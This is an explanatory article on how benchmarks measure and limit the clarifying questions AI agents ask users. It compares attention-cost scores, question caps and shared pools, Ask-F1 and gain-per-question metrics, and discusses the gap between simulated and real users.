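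Users gave the trained model an overall rating of 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the untrained model's 3.45. The trained model solved 71 per cent of the problems, only slightly more than the 70 per cent it solved before training and well below GPT-5's 85 per cent. Its ratings therefore probably depended a lot on how it interacted with users.

Real users also reported more high-effort questions from the trained model than from the other two, although such questions had been negligible in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference between simulated and real effort. A simulated user has the precise request in its prompt and can produce any detail from it at once, whereas a participant had to find the detail in a bug report that someone else had written, and then understand it. Some participants complained that the agent's questions were too general, too numerous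 or repetitive, and that it went in circles when they couldn't give it the details it asked for.

The study supports the training as a whole but can't isolate the effect of the effort reward, because nobody tried the version trained without it. It also shows that a question the simulator rates as easy may not be easy for a person.

### Models as judges and as users

Both measures depend on a language model to score effort. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs more thoroughly. On 80 pairs of requests for each score, their judge agreed with human annotators 90 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Grok-4.6, a model from another company, was given the same instructions and agreed with the annotators on value only 77 per cent of the time. This shows that evaluators can't swap in a new judge without checking it against people again, but not that Grok is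 a worse judge in general, because the researchers had refined the instructions using the first judge.

The first judge also favoured requests written by models from its own developer, OpenAI. Human annotators found those requests more readable too, but by a smaller margin. The judge's preference matters little when comparing two versions of the same agent, but it can affect rankings of agents from different companies, especially if their scores are close.

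In UserVille, the model that plays the user also classifies how much effort the agent's questions take. The same trained agent passed the effort measure in 75.6 per cent of sessions when GPT-5-Nano played the user and 89.5 per cent when GPT-5 did, while its task score rose by less than two points. Changing only the simulated user could therefore make an agent appear much less burdensome.

A simulated user's instructions can matter just as much. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues told the simulated user to answer the agent's questions but volunteer nothing else. When they restored τ-bench's original instructions for a sample of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's user-attention cost fell by 47 per cent and GPT-4.1's by 24 per cent. They don't claim that either set of instructions is more realistic. Much of the measured burden may come from how little the simulated user volunteers, so the user-attention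 cost on one benchmark is weak evidence of how often an agent would bother real customers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and the same agent was then run with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, which were more cooperative and gave more information up front. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

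Models also rated the experience more generously than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher by 18 per cent of the scale. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

Simulated users don't get tired. They have no other work to return to, and they will answer a fifteenth question as readily as the first. Zhang and colleagues tell theirs to keep going until the task is complete. Telling simulated users to be impatient may not fix this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google test in which simulated shoppers were told to quit if they became too annoyed, but still didn't behave much like real shoppers.

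The user-attention cost doesn't account for fatigue either, because it adds up requests one at a time. The annotators might have noticed fatigue building up in a long conversation, but they were only reading about someone else's interaction with the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend larger studies in which people use the agents themselves and report their effort, fatigue and willingness to continue.

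Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, come closer to this. They asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half the participants answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations without questions. Only 17 per cent of those who answered questions agreed that doing so was extra effort, and as a group they were more satisfied with the assistant than those who were asked nothing. The result is probably close to a best case, because the questions were easy, had been screened for usefulness, and did not interrupt other work. Still, it suggests that a fixed penalty per question can overstate the burden of a good one.

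The questions also changed how participants reviewed the assistant's recommendations. Those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Two of every three recommendations contained a planted error, such as a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline. Participants accepted 52 per cent of these unchanged if they had answered questions, and 39 per cent if they hadn't. Those who had answered questions were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

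Some of the shorter review was probably justified, because the answers had made the recommendations fit better. Participants who answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76 per cent against 61 per cent. They had nothing to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than they would if they were buying the lock. But an evaluator who timed only the review would conclude that the questions saved 26 seconds, even though people needed some of that time to catch the errors. The user-attention cost would include the questions but not their effect on checking.

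## Limits on the number of questions

Evaluators can limit how many questions an agent asks, even if they can't quantify how much each one burdens the user. This limit is called a question budget. Most evaluators set it as a cap for each task, so the agent can ask up to *N* questions and the test blocks any more.

### A cap as a price

A cap is an extreme kind of price. If *C*(*n*) is the total charge for asking *n* questions, the main options are:

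- a flat price: *C*(*n*) = *pn*;
- a cap: *C*(*n*) = 0 if *n* ≤ *N*, and infinite if *n* > *N*;
- a free allowance followed by a price: *C*(*n*) = *p* × max(0, *n* − *N*).

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) limits its agents to ten questions per episode. It also penalizes messages over a set length, which in the main runs is 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user.

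If a cap is the only limit, the agent is not penalized for pointless questions within it and cannot ask a vital question after reaching it. A cap also has the same effect as charging a price per question, but that price differs between tasks. Suppose the three best questions in a hypothetical task would save the user $20, $6 and $1. A cap of one is equivalent to any price between $6 and $20, because either way the agent asks only the first question. If the best questions in another task would save $500, $300 and $100, the same cap is equivalent to a price between $300 and $500. The cap is therefore strictest in tasks where questions would save the user the most.

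### One limit per task or a shared pool

Evaluators can instead give the agent a pool of questions to spread over several tasks. With a pool of four for the two tasks above, an agent with good judgment would ask the questions worth $500, $300, $100 and $20. It would ask the same four if every question in both tasks cost, say, $10.

The difference between a per-task cap and a shared pool of questions is larger when a task needs several answers before any of them helps. If two of ten tasks need three questions each and the other eight need none, a cap of one question per task permits ten questions but is too low to resolve either hard task. A shared pool of six is enough to resolve both. A cap of three per task is also enough, but it permits thirty questions, and an agent could waste 24 of them on the easy tasks without exceeding the limit.

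A pool is harder for the agent, which has to recognise the easy tasks and save its questions for tasks it hasn't seen yet. If it asks one pointless question early, it has five left and can finish only one of the hard tasks. A pool also makes testing harder, because the result on each task depends on how many questions the agent has already asked, so evaluators would need to run the tasks in several orders.

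Still, a pool is closer to how attention works when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models a person who can answer at most one question per period, so answering one agent keeps the others waiting. In one example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the missing detail in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10 per cent chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is the least urgent but needs a detail that only the person knows, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

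Neither a score calculated from one task at a time nor a fixed cap per task can get both cases right. In the same model, agents that plan as if no other agent will question the person tend to ask too often and search too little. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounts for how much the tasks in each pair delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The policy knew how likely each search was to succeed, which a real agent would have to estimate.

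### Caps of one, two and three

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of caps so far, using eight models on 382 customer service tasks, three times each. The tasks covered retail, airline and telecom support, plus an online shop where the simulated shopper opens with a request like "Find me milks & creams" and mentions dietary needs, package size and price limit only when asked. The prompt stated the agent's question limit. Once the agent reached it, the test blocked further optional questions and instructed the agent to continue with the information it had.

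| Limit per task | Attention cost saved | Reward (0–100) | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The "total reward kept" column makes caps look better than they are. Agents that asked no optional questions still earned 35.4 points, or 72 per cent of what they earned with no limit, so even a cap of zero would seem to keep most of the reward. The last column removes this head start. If *R*₀ is the reward with no questions, *R*_N the reward under the cap and *R*_∞ the reward with no limit, the share of the gain kept is

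(*R*_N − *R*₀) / (*R*_∞ − *R*₀)

For a cap of one question, that is 6.9 out of 14.0 points, or 49 per cent. Even this figure may be too high, because nobody tuned the agents to work without questions. A better no-question agent would raise *R*₀ and lower the share kept under each cap.

The shop also differed greatly from the other tasks, which the average doesn't show. With one question, agents kept 93 per cent of the gain in the shop but only 20 to 35 per cent elsewhere. One question achieves more in the shop because a shopper can state several requirements in one reply. Without a limit, agents in the shop asked only 1.28 questions per session, and a cap of three raised their attention cost by 10 per cent. A cap can't cause extra questions by itself, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt that announced it, which evidently encouraged agents to ask more.

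Prompting agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16 per cent and lowered reward by 2.4 points. A cap of three questions reduced the cost by 36 per cent and lowered reward by 2.8 points. A gate that estimated the value of each question did not reduce the attention cost in the main experiment.

The questions removed by a cap of three earned about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, compared with 3.5 for the average model's questions overall. Whether 1.8 points justify a unit of attention depends on the person, so the experiment reports reward and cost separately.

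### The right cap depends on the agent and the task

In telecom support, GPT-6 Astra scored 65 points when limited to one question, 78 with two and 84 with three. GPT-4.1 scored about 25 at each limit, compared with 24 when it asked no questions. Lowering the limit from three questions to one would therefore reduce GPT-6 Astra's score by 19 points, but it would spare GPT-4.1's users some questions that barely improve its score.

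To choose a cap for each model, Zhang and colleagues had to assume a weight for attention cost. At three reward points per unit of attention cost, GPT-6 Astra did best with a cap of three questions, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. At one point per unit, six of the eight did best with no cap. At ten points, every model did best with a cap of one, among the caps compared. The weight made more difference than the choice of model. At three points per unit, giving each model its own cap improved the combined score by only 0.9 points over a cap of two for all.

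Caps helped less in interactive research, where five models had to identify something from a vague description. The simulated user had 2 to 20 further clues and gave them out one at a time in reply to general questions. On average, caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by 16 per cent and lowered the reward by 3.1 points from 32.7. In customer service, the three caps reduced the attention cost by an average of 54 per cent and the reward by 4.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different caps and models, but it makes sense that a cap does more damage when each answer supplies one necessary clue.

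Caps also worked when the simulated customers followed τ-bench's original instructions. A cap of two questions halved GPT-4.1's attention cost without lowering its average reward. A cap of one cut GPT-6 Astra's attention cost by 39 per cent and lowered its average reward by 2.5 points. This check used only 20 tasks in each of three domains.

Asking more questions doesn't always raise the success rate, even when there is no penalty for asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the maximum number of clarifications on airline and retail tasks. Average success rose from about 15 per cent with no clarifications to over 21 per cent at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose further. Real agents evidently don't always ignore unhelpful answers, so a cap can improve task results as well as reduce the burden on the user.

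### Checking each question against a memory

A cap limits how many questions reach the user but doesn't help the agent choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a review step. When the agent drafts an optional question, a second call to the same model checks it against a memory of the session. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the agent could find the answer in the memory or with a tool.

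The memory keeps the user's words verbatim, and the model can add to this record but not rewrite it. A separate summary holds the task's progress and the tool results. Keeping the two apart should stop the agent from confusing a fact with a preference. For example, if the shop has a larger size in stock, that doesn't mean the customer wants to exchange for it.

Under the same caps, review reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13 per cent and lowered reward by 0.8 points. Most of the reduction came from asking less often, but review was also selective, removing 20 per cent of the questions that the judge scored 4 or below out of 10 for value and only 5 per cent of those scored 8 or above. Review made no detectable difference to reward compared with plain caps that used the same amount of attention.

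Without the memory, review removed good and bad questions at similar rates and earned slightly less reward than a plain cap at equal cost. The memory helped the reviewer catch repeated questions, such as when GPT-6 Astra asked telecom customers for the same phone number again. The rate of repeated phone-line questions was 36 per cent when the reviewer had only a short stretch of recent evidence, 18 per cent with a longer stretch, and 1 per cent with the permanent record.

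The improvement in question quality is less certain than the reduction in the number of questions. With Grok-4.6 as the judge, the rise in question value was much smaller and could be due to chance. The benefit also depended on the simulated user. With a cap of one question, review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what it asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the simulated user's original instructions.

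In the shop, the reviewer blocked too many questions. It treated options on a product page as the shopper's preferences, so it could block a question about the shopper's waist size because the page listed the sizes available. As a result, 27 per cent of sessions had no questions, compared with 11 per cent under a plain cap, and the agents learned 23 per cent of the shoppers' hidden requirements instead of 28 per cent. The questions they did ask scored well, but the value score doesn't count useful questions that were never sent.

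Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, such as the earlier reply that contained the answer. This raised reward in the shop from 40.0 to 45.2 for three GPT models. During development, the requirement seemed to lower reward in retail support, so they used it only in the shop.

### Turn limits, quotas and lists

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which removes details from exam-style questions or adds false claims to them. The agent gets three turns and must answer on the last, so it can ask questions in at most two messages. In a sample of the tasks with details removed, an average of 3.7 details were missing per task.

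Like any count of messages, a turn limit encourages agents to put several questions in one message. The training method that accompanies AskBench also rewards this, giving a message 0.8 for asking about some of the missing details and 1.0 for asking about all of them. An agent trained this way could stay within a tight limit by sending the user a long list of questions in a single message.

AskBench's "Hard" version allows two turns and requires the first to be purely a question, so it sets a minimum of one question as well as a maximum. On tasks with missing details, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57 per cent to under 6 per cent, while a small model trained by the researchers fell from 62 to 27 per cent. Much of the drop reflects failure to follow the format rather than the lost opportunity to ask. On tasks with false claims, Gemini broke the format by answering on the first turn in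 387 of 400 cases, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 1 per cent.

*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires each model to ask exactly one, two or three questions about a vague web search request, then gives the clarified request to a fixed search agent. GPT-5.2 came first with one question and ERNIE-4.5-Turbo-128K with three, so the limit a benchmark sets can change which model comes first. Because the models had to use the whole quota, the results don't show which of them would stop asking at the right point.

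Zhang and colleagues also class SpecBench as a benchmark that limits queries, but its agents don't question a user. *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a design proposal from a software project such as Kubernetes or Rust and asks it to list the proposal's defects. It then compares the agent's list with a reference list of the problems that expert reviewers raised at the time. The agent can list up to 1.25 times as many defects as the reference list, rounded up, so ten reference defects allow thirteen entries. The limit is there because an endless list would overwhelm the experts who have to read it.

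If five of the thirteen entries match, the agent scores five out of ten, ignoring the extra weight on defects that reviewers agreed were important. The other eight entries do not lower its score, so filling the list, even with guesses, can only help. This scoring is reasonable for finding defects, since an entry missing from the reference list may still be a real problem. In a test of questions to a user, it would reward an agent for asking as many questions as it is allowed, whether or not it needed to.

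SpecBench's limit has the advantage of growing with the amount of missing information. For the ten tasks above, the same rule would allow four questions in each hard task and none in the easy ones, which is enough to resolve everything. But an agent that knew its limit could tell from it which tasks were incomplete, so the test would no longer show whether the agent could work that out itself. Outside a test, nobody has the reference list needed to set the limit.

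### When a cap is the right choice

A cap is useful when attention is scarce and nobody knows how to value it. A supervisor who has time for twenty questions a day can set a limit of twenty without deciding how much each question must improve task success to be justified. A cap also guarantees a maximum, whereas an agent that is only penalized for each question can keep asking all day if it overestimates the value of its questions. One shared pool of twenty questions is usually better for the supervisor than twenty separate limits of one.

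A cap is a poor choice when a few tasks need many questions, especially if mistakes on those tasks are costly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 of 100 tasks need one question and the last needs five to avoid a $5,000 mistake. With a cap of one, the agent still succeeds in at least 99 per cent of tasks. If it would guess wrong on the last task half the time, the cap saves four interruptions but causes an expected loss of $2,500. An evaluator who looked only at average success and the number of questions would probably approve of the cap.

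The order in which questions arise also matters. An airline agent allowed one question might use it to ask about the customer's $4 seat preference, then discover that the booking would make the customer forfeit $152 of a travel certificate. With a fixed penalty for each question, the agent could ask again, but under a cap it has to save its question without knowing whether anything more important will come up.

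A low question count doesn't always indicate a better arrangement either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* works through a case in which letting an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer first makes it worthwhile to ask immediately instead of searching first. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but the total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finishes sooner. A cap strict enough to prevent the early question would make the outcome worse.

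Evaluators can avoid some of the harm by leaving essential confirmations outside the cap. Zhang and colleagues instructed agents in the prompt that they must still obtain any confirmation the rules require before a consequential action. Without that exemption, an agent that had used up its questions would have to choose between breaking the rules and abandoning the task. Evaluators also need to decide what an agent should do when it runs out of questions. In this experiment, the agent received a refusal message with instructions to use reasonable defaults and its best judgement. That is fine for choosing a seat, but before an irreversible payment it would be safer to stop and report that the task is unfinished.

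## Scores that compare good questions with wasted ones

A cap on questions counts useful and useless ones equally. Some benchmarks score an agent on how many of its questions were useful, or on how much its success improved for each question it asked. These scores include an implicit penalty per question, which an evaluator can calculate as the drop in score when the agent asks one more useless question.

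### Ask-F1

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps, which they call blockers, in 300 tasks, with three to five in each task. Half the tasks involve changing code in a large software project, and half involve turning a plain-English question into a database query. Some blockers are missing facts, such as the time limit that defines "quick pit stops" in a request to count them. Others are ambiguous or contradictory, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

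An agent needs to resolve every blocker to pass. To check this, the researchers kept only tasks that models passed at most 5 per cent of the time without asking, and that at least one model usually passed when it had all the answers.

Because the simulated human answers only questions that target a blocker, a program can label every question as relevant or irrelevant. It then calculates:

- question precision = relevant questions ÷ questions asked;
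- blocker recall = blockers resolved ÷ blockers in the task;
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for very low precision with high recall.

One question can resolve at most one blocker, so an agent gains no advantage by packing several questions into a message. Ning and colleagues similarly split a message that requests several values into separate pieces, but they count several suggested answers to one decision as a single piece. Both methods therefore count questions, whereas the user-attention cost starts from messages.

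The table shows how four models did. Success means passing at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
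| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to decide what to ask. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, so they had little chance of resolving three to five blockers. Newer models have closed much of the gap. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 per cent.

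In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's coding agent Codex that it must ask questions and would fail if it didn't, and barred it from inferring answers from the code. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and its success rate from 7 to 53 per cent. The improvement seems worth the extra questions, but we can't judge that from the success rate alone, because it would be the same if Codex had asked forty questions to get that result.

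Ask-F1 does fall when an agent wastes questions, but it can conflict with success rate in ways that are hard to defend. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest success rate, while GPT-5.4 scored nearly six points higher on Ask-F1 but completed only 1.3 per cent of tasks. This is partly because Ask-F1 gives credit for each blocker an agent asks about, but the agent must resolve all of them to complete the task. An agent that asks two perfect questions about a task with four blockers scores 66.7 per cent, even though it will almost certainly fail and the user will have answered both questions for nothing.

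### The hidden price of a wasted question

Suppose a task has *B* blockers and the agent has asked *n* questions, of which *h* each resolved a different blocker. Ask-F1 then simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2*h* / (*n* + *B*)

One more wasted question raises *n* by one and leaves everything else alone, so it costs

2*h* / (*n* + *B*) − 2*h* / (*n* + 1 + *B*) = Ask-F1 / (*n* + *B* + 1)

The price depends on the agent's record. Here is what it comes to for an agent that has found two of four blockers:

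| Questions asked | Wasted so far | Ask-F1 | Cost of one more wasted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 66.7 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | 2 | 50.0 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 8 | 28.6 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 18 | 16.7 | 0.7 points |

An agent's first useless question lowers its score five times as much as its ninth. User burden would suggest the opposite, since someone who has just answered eight pointless questions is probably more annoyed by the ninth than by the first. An agent that hasn't found any blockers has a score of zero, so useless questions don't lower it at all.

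By the same formula, another question raises the expected score when its probability *q* of resolving a new blocker is greater than *h* / (*n* + *B*), which is half the current Ask-F1. The agent with two clean questions should ask another only if it has more than a one in three chance of resolving a new blocker. After ten questions, the threshold is one in seven.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a general version of this result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. A classifier is a program that decides which items belong to a category. If its probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by accepting every item whose probability of belonging is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. They contrast this with ordinary decisions that weigh one kind of error against another, where the threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is.

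They also showed that a classifier with no information about which items belong should accept all of them. This is a problem for Ask-F1, because an agent that can't tell which of its questions are useful maximises its expected score by asking them all. If such an agent has thought of 20 questions, four of which would each resolve one of the four blockers, its expected Ask-F1 is 22 per cent when it asks five at random and 33 per cent when it asks all 20.

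Trinh and colleagues claim that Ask-F1 "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam". In their example, an agent finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions and scores only 14.5 per cent. An agent that asked one relevant question and stopped would score 33.3 per cent. They are right that spam can't earn a high score, and Ask-F1 does rank an agent that asks far too many questions below one that is reasonably selective.

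But a score that is useful for ranking agents may give them little incentive to improve. For the agent that has asked 50 questions, one more wasted question lowers the score by about a quarter of a point, while finding the last blocker would add 3.3 points. The agent can therefore raise its expected score by continuing to ask as long as each question has more than about a 7 per cent chance of finding that blocker. A developer would have to remove dozens of the agent's useless questions to see a clear improvement in its score.

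Taken literally, the definition also rewards repetition. A question counts as relevant if it targets any blocker, even one the agent has already resolved. If the agent that found two of four blockers in ten questions repeated a good question ten more times, its precision would rise from 20 to 60 per cent and its Ask-F1 from 28.6 to 54.5.

A related objection comes from record linkage, the work of deciding which entries in two databases refer to the same person. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, showed that F1 is also a weighted average of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the method under test. In the notation above, recall gets a weight of *B* / (*n* + *B*) and precision gets the rest. With four blockers, recall counts for 67 per cent of the score of an agent that asks two questions and 29 per cent of the score of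 one that asks ten. (The extra weight on precision doesn't make the next wasted question expensive, because precision is already low and hardly moves.)

Hand and Christen argue that the user and the problem should determine how much recall matters, so comparing methods under different weights is unfair. They recommend comparing methods that accept the same number of matches. For agents, that would mean comparing Ask-F1 only between agents that ask equally often. The restriction is sound, but it rules out comparing agents that ask a lot with agents that ask a little, which is most of what an evaluator wants from a single score.

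Trinh and colleagues didn't train on Ask-F1 directly, because a score that arrives only at the end of a task gives a model little to learn from. Their training reward adds 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker, plus the share of blockers found. It deducts 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, which also removes the benefit of repetition. In a task with four blockers, a useful question adds 0.55 and a wasted one subtracts 0.1, so the agent should ask whenever a question has more than about a 15 per cent chance of being useful, no matter how many it has already wasted.

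Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, in separate runs on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks. *HiL-Bench* reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on 30 held-out database tasks and by 17 on 30 held-out coding tasks. Success rates rose too, and a model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking questions in coding tasks. The training evidently works, but the results support a fixed penalty as much as they support Ask-F1.

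### Gain per question

Ask-F1 needs a list of the right questions. *LHAW* avoids this by measuring what asking does for task success.

Its designers took complete instructions from three existing benchmarks and used a language model to find details they could remove. In one office task, they deleted the request to calculate each employee's total earnings but left the instruction to create a payroll file. They then ran agents on the shortened versions. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents failed every time on 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the missing detail on the other 70, which were classed as harmless. The harmless versions are valuable because the agent shouldn't need to ask anything in them, and HiL-Bench has no tasks of this kind.

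Each agent attempts every task with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. Gain per question is the percentage-point improvement in success rate divided by the total number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that use many software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs and its success rate rose by 32 points, for a gain per question of 0.17. Because the divisor is a total, doubling the number of tasks would halve the score even if the agent behaved the same way, so scores are best compared within a benchmark.

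| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | Success without asking | Gain from asking | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47.0% | +31.0 | 0.15 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46.0% | +26.0 | 0.16 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42.0% | +32.0 | 0.07 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39.0% | +32.0 | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44.0% | +21.0 | 0.15 |
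| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 31.8% | +7.1 | 0.08 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 31.7% | +4.8 | 0.24 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 33.8% | +6.5 | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29.4% | +5.9 | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 31.8% | +4.2 | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69.0% | +4.0 | 0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69.0% | +22.0 | 0.08 |
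| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79.0% | +0.0 | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73.0% | −1.0 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in the largest share of runs on every benchmark. It had the largest gain on SWE-Bench Pro and tied for the largest on MCP-Atlas. However, its gain per question was the lowest on MCP-Atlas and tied for the lowest on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work.

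Some of this questioning is wasted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. A model that reviewed the questions also judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much clarification in 38 per cent of the runs where it asked anything, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an agent wasted questions, though. Suppose its first question would raise its success rate by 20 points, its second by 10 and its third by 3, and that each question burdens the user as much as a 5-point drop in success rate would.

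| Questions | Total gain | Gain per question | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 33 | 11 | 18 |

The second question is worth asking because it gains 10 points and the penalty for asking is only 5. But it lowers the average gain per question from 20 to 15, so ranking agents by that average favors the one that stops too early. Most sensible agents will ask their best questions first, so their average will usually fall as they ask more, whether or not the later questions are justified.

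A further question raises the ratio of points gained to questions asked only if it gains more than the agent's earlier questions did on average. An agent that has averaged 20 points per question must therefore gain more than 20 from its next question to raise its score, while an agent that has averaged 2 needs to gain only more than 2. Ask-F1 has the same flaw, because an agent with a better record needs a better reason to ask again.

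Dividing by the number of questions also makes a score hard to interpret when that number is very small. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of runs without any gain in success, so both have a gain per question of 0.00. When gain is measured by partial progress instead of complete success, Sonnet's figure on the same benchmark rises to 0.15, the best of the four models, and GPT-5.2's falls to 0.03.

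GPT-5.2 gains 6.5 points on TheAgentCompany and Gemini 3 Pro gains 4.8, but whether GPT-5.2's result is better depends on how much the extra questions burden the user. *LHAW* tests how agents respond to busy and available users, but leaves the question of how to value users' time to future work.

### Turns, needless questions and pruning

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how quickly coding agents get the details they need. Its score, average turns to clarify, is the average turn at which the agent first obtained each missing detail, counting only the details it obtained, and lower is better.

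The average turn count leaves out anything the agent never asked about. CodeLlama-70B averaged 1.60 turns and obtained 39 per cent of the missing details, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.90 turns and obtained 93 per cent. Judged by turns alone, CodeLlama-70B looks more efficient, even though it missed most of the details.

Li and colleagues therefore also propose efficiency-adjusted recall. A detail obtained on turn *t* scores 1 / log₂(*t* + 1), which is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. A detail the agent never obtains scores 0. Claude Opus 4.1 is well ahead on this measure, at about 0.61 to 0.28. But neither measure directly penalises irrelevant questions, so an agent could send 20 questions in its first message and get full credit if they covered everything.

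In *COCORELI*, Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025) explicitly use precision, recall and F1 as a proxy for user burden. Their system follows instructions for building structures from small parts on a grid and can't place a part until it has every required detail. They count a question about something the user has already specified as an unnecessary interruption. They also count failing to ask about a missing detail as a burden, because the user then has to step in. Bhar and colleagues acknowledge that actual users may perceive the burden differently.

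F1 weights needless questions and missed details equally. It is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + needless questions + missed details), so each needless question or missed detail adds one to the denominator. Equal weighting is strange for this task in particular, where the system can't correct a misplaced part.

How F1 weighs precision against recall matters when developers use it to decide which questions to drop. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing clarifying questions in coding tasks, includes a step that skips questions the user's earlier answers have made unnecessary. Compared with asking every candidate question, this step raised average precision from 21.57 to 45.42 per cent and lowered recall from 50.16 to 38.01 per cent. F1 improved for all four coding agents tested.

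If each useful question covers one gap, then for every 100 gaps the step removes about 137 wasted questions and loses about 12 useful answers. These figures are rough because the percentages are averages across agents and some candidates probably overlap. The step is worthwhile only if missing a useful answer does less harm than asking about 11 wasted questions, and we can't tell from the improvement in F1 whether it does.

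### What a missed question would have cost

None of these scores reflect how much worse the result would have been if the agent hadn't asked. This matters little in HiL-Bench, where every blocker is serious enough to make the task fail, but outside the benchmark the consequences of missing information vary widely.

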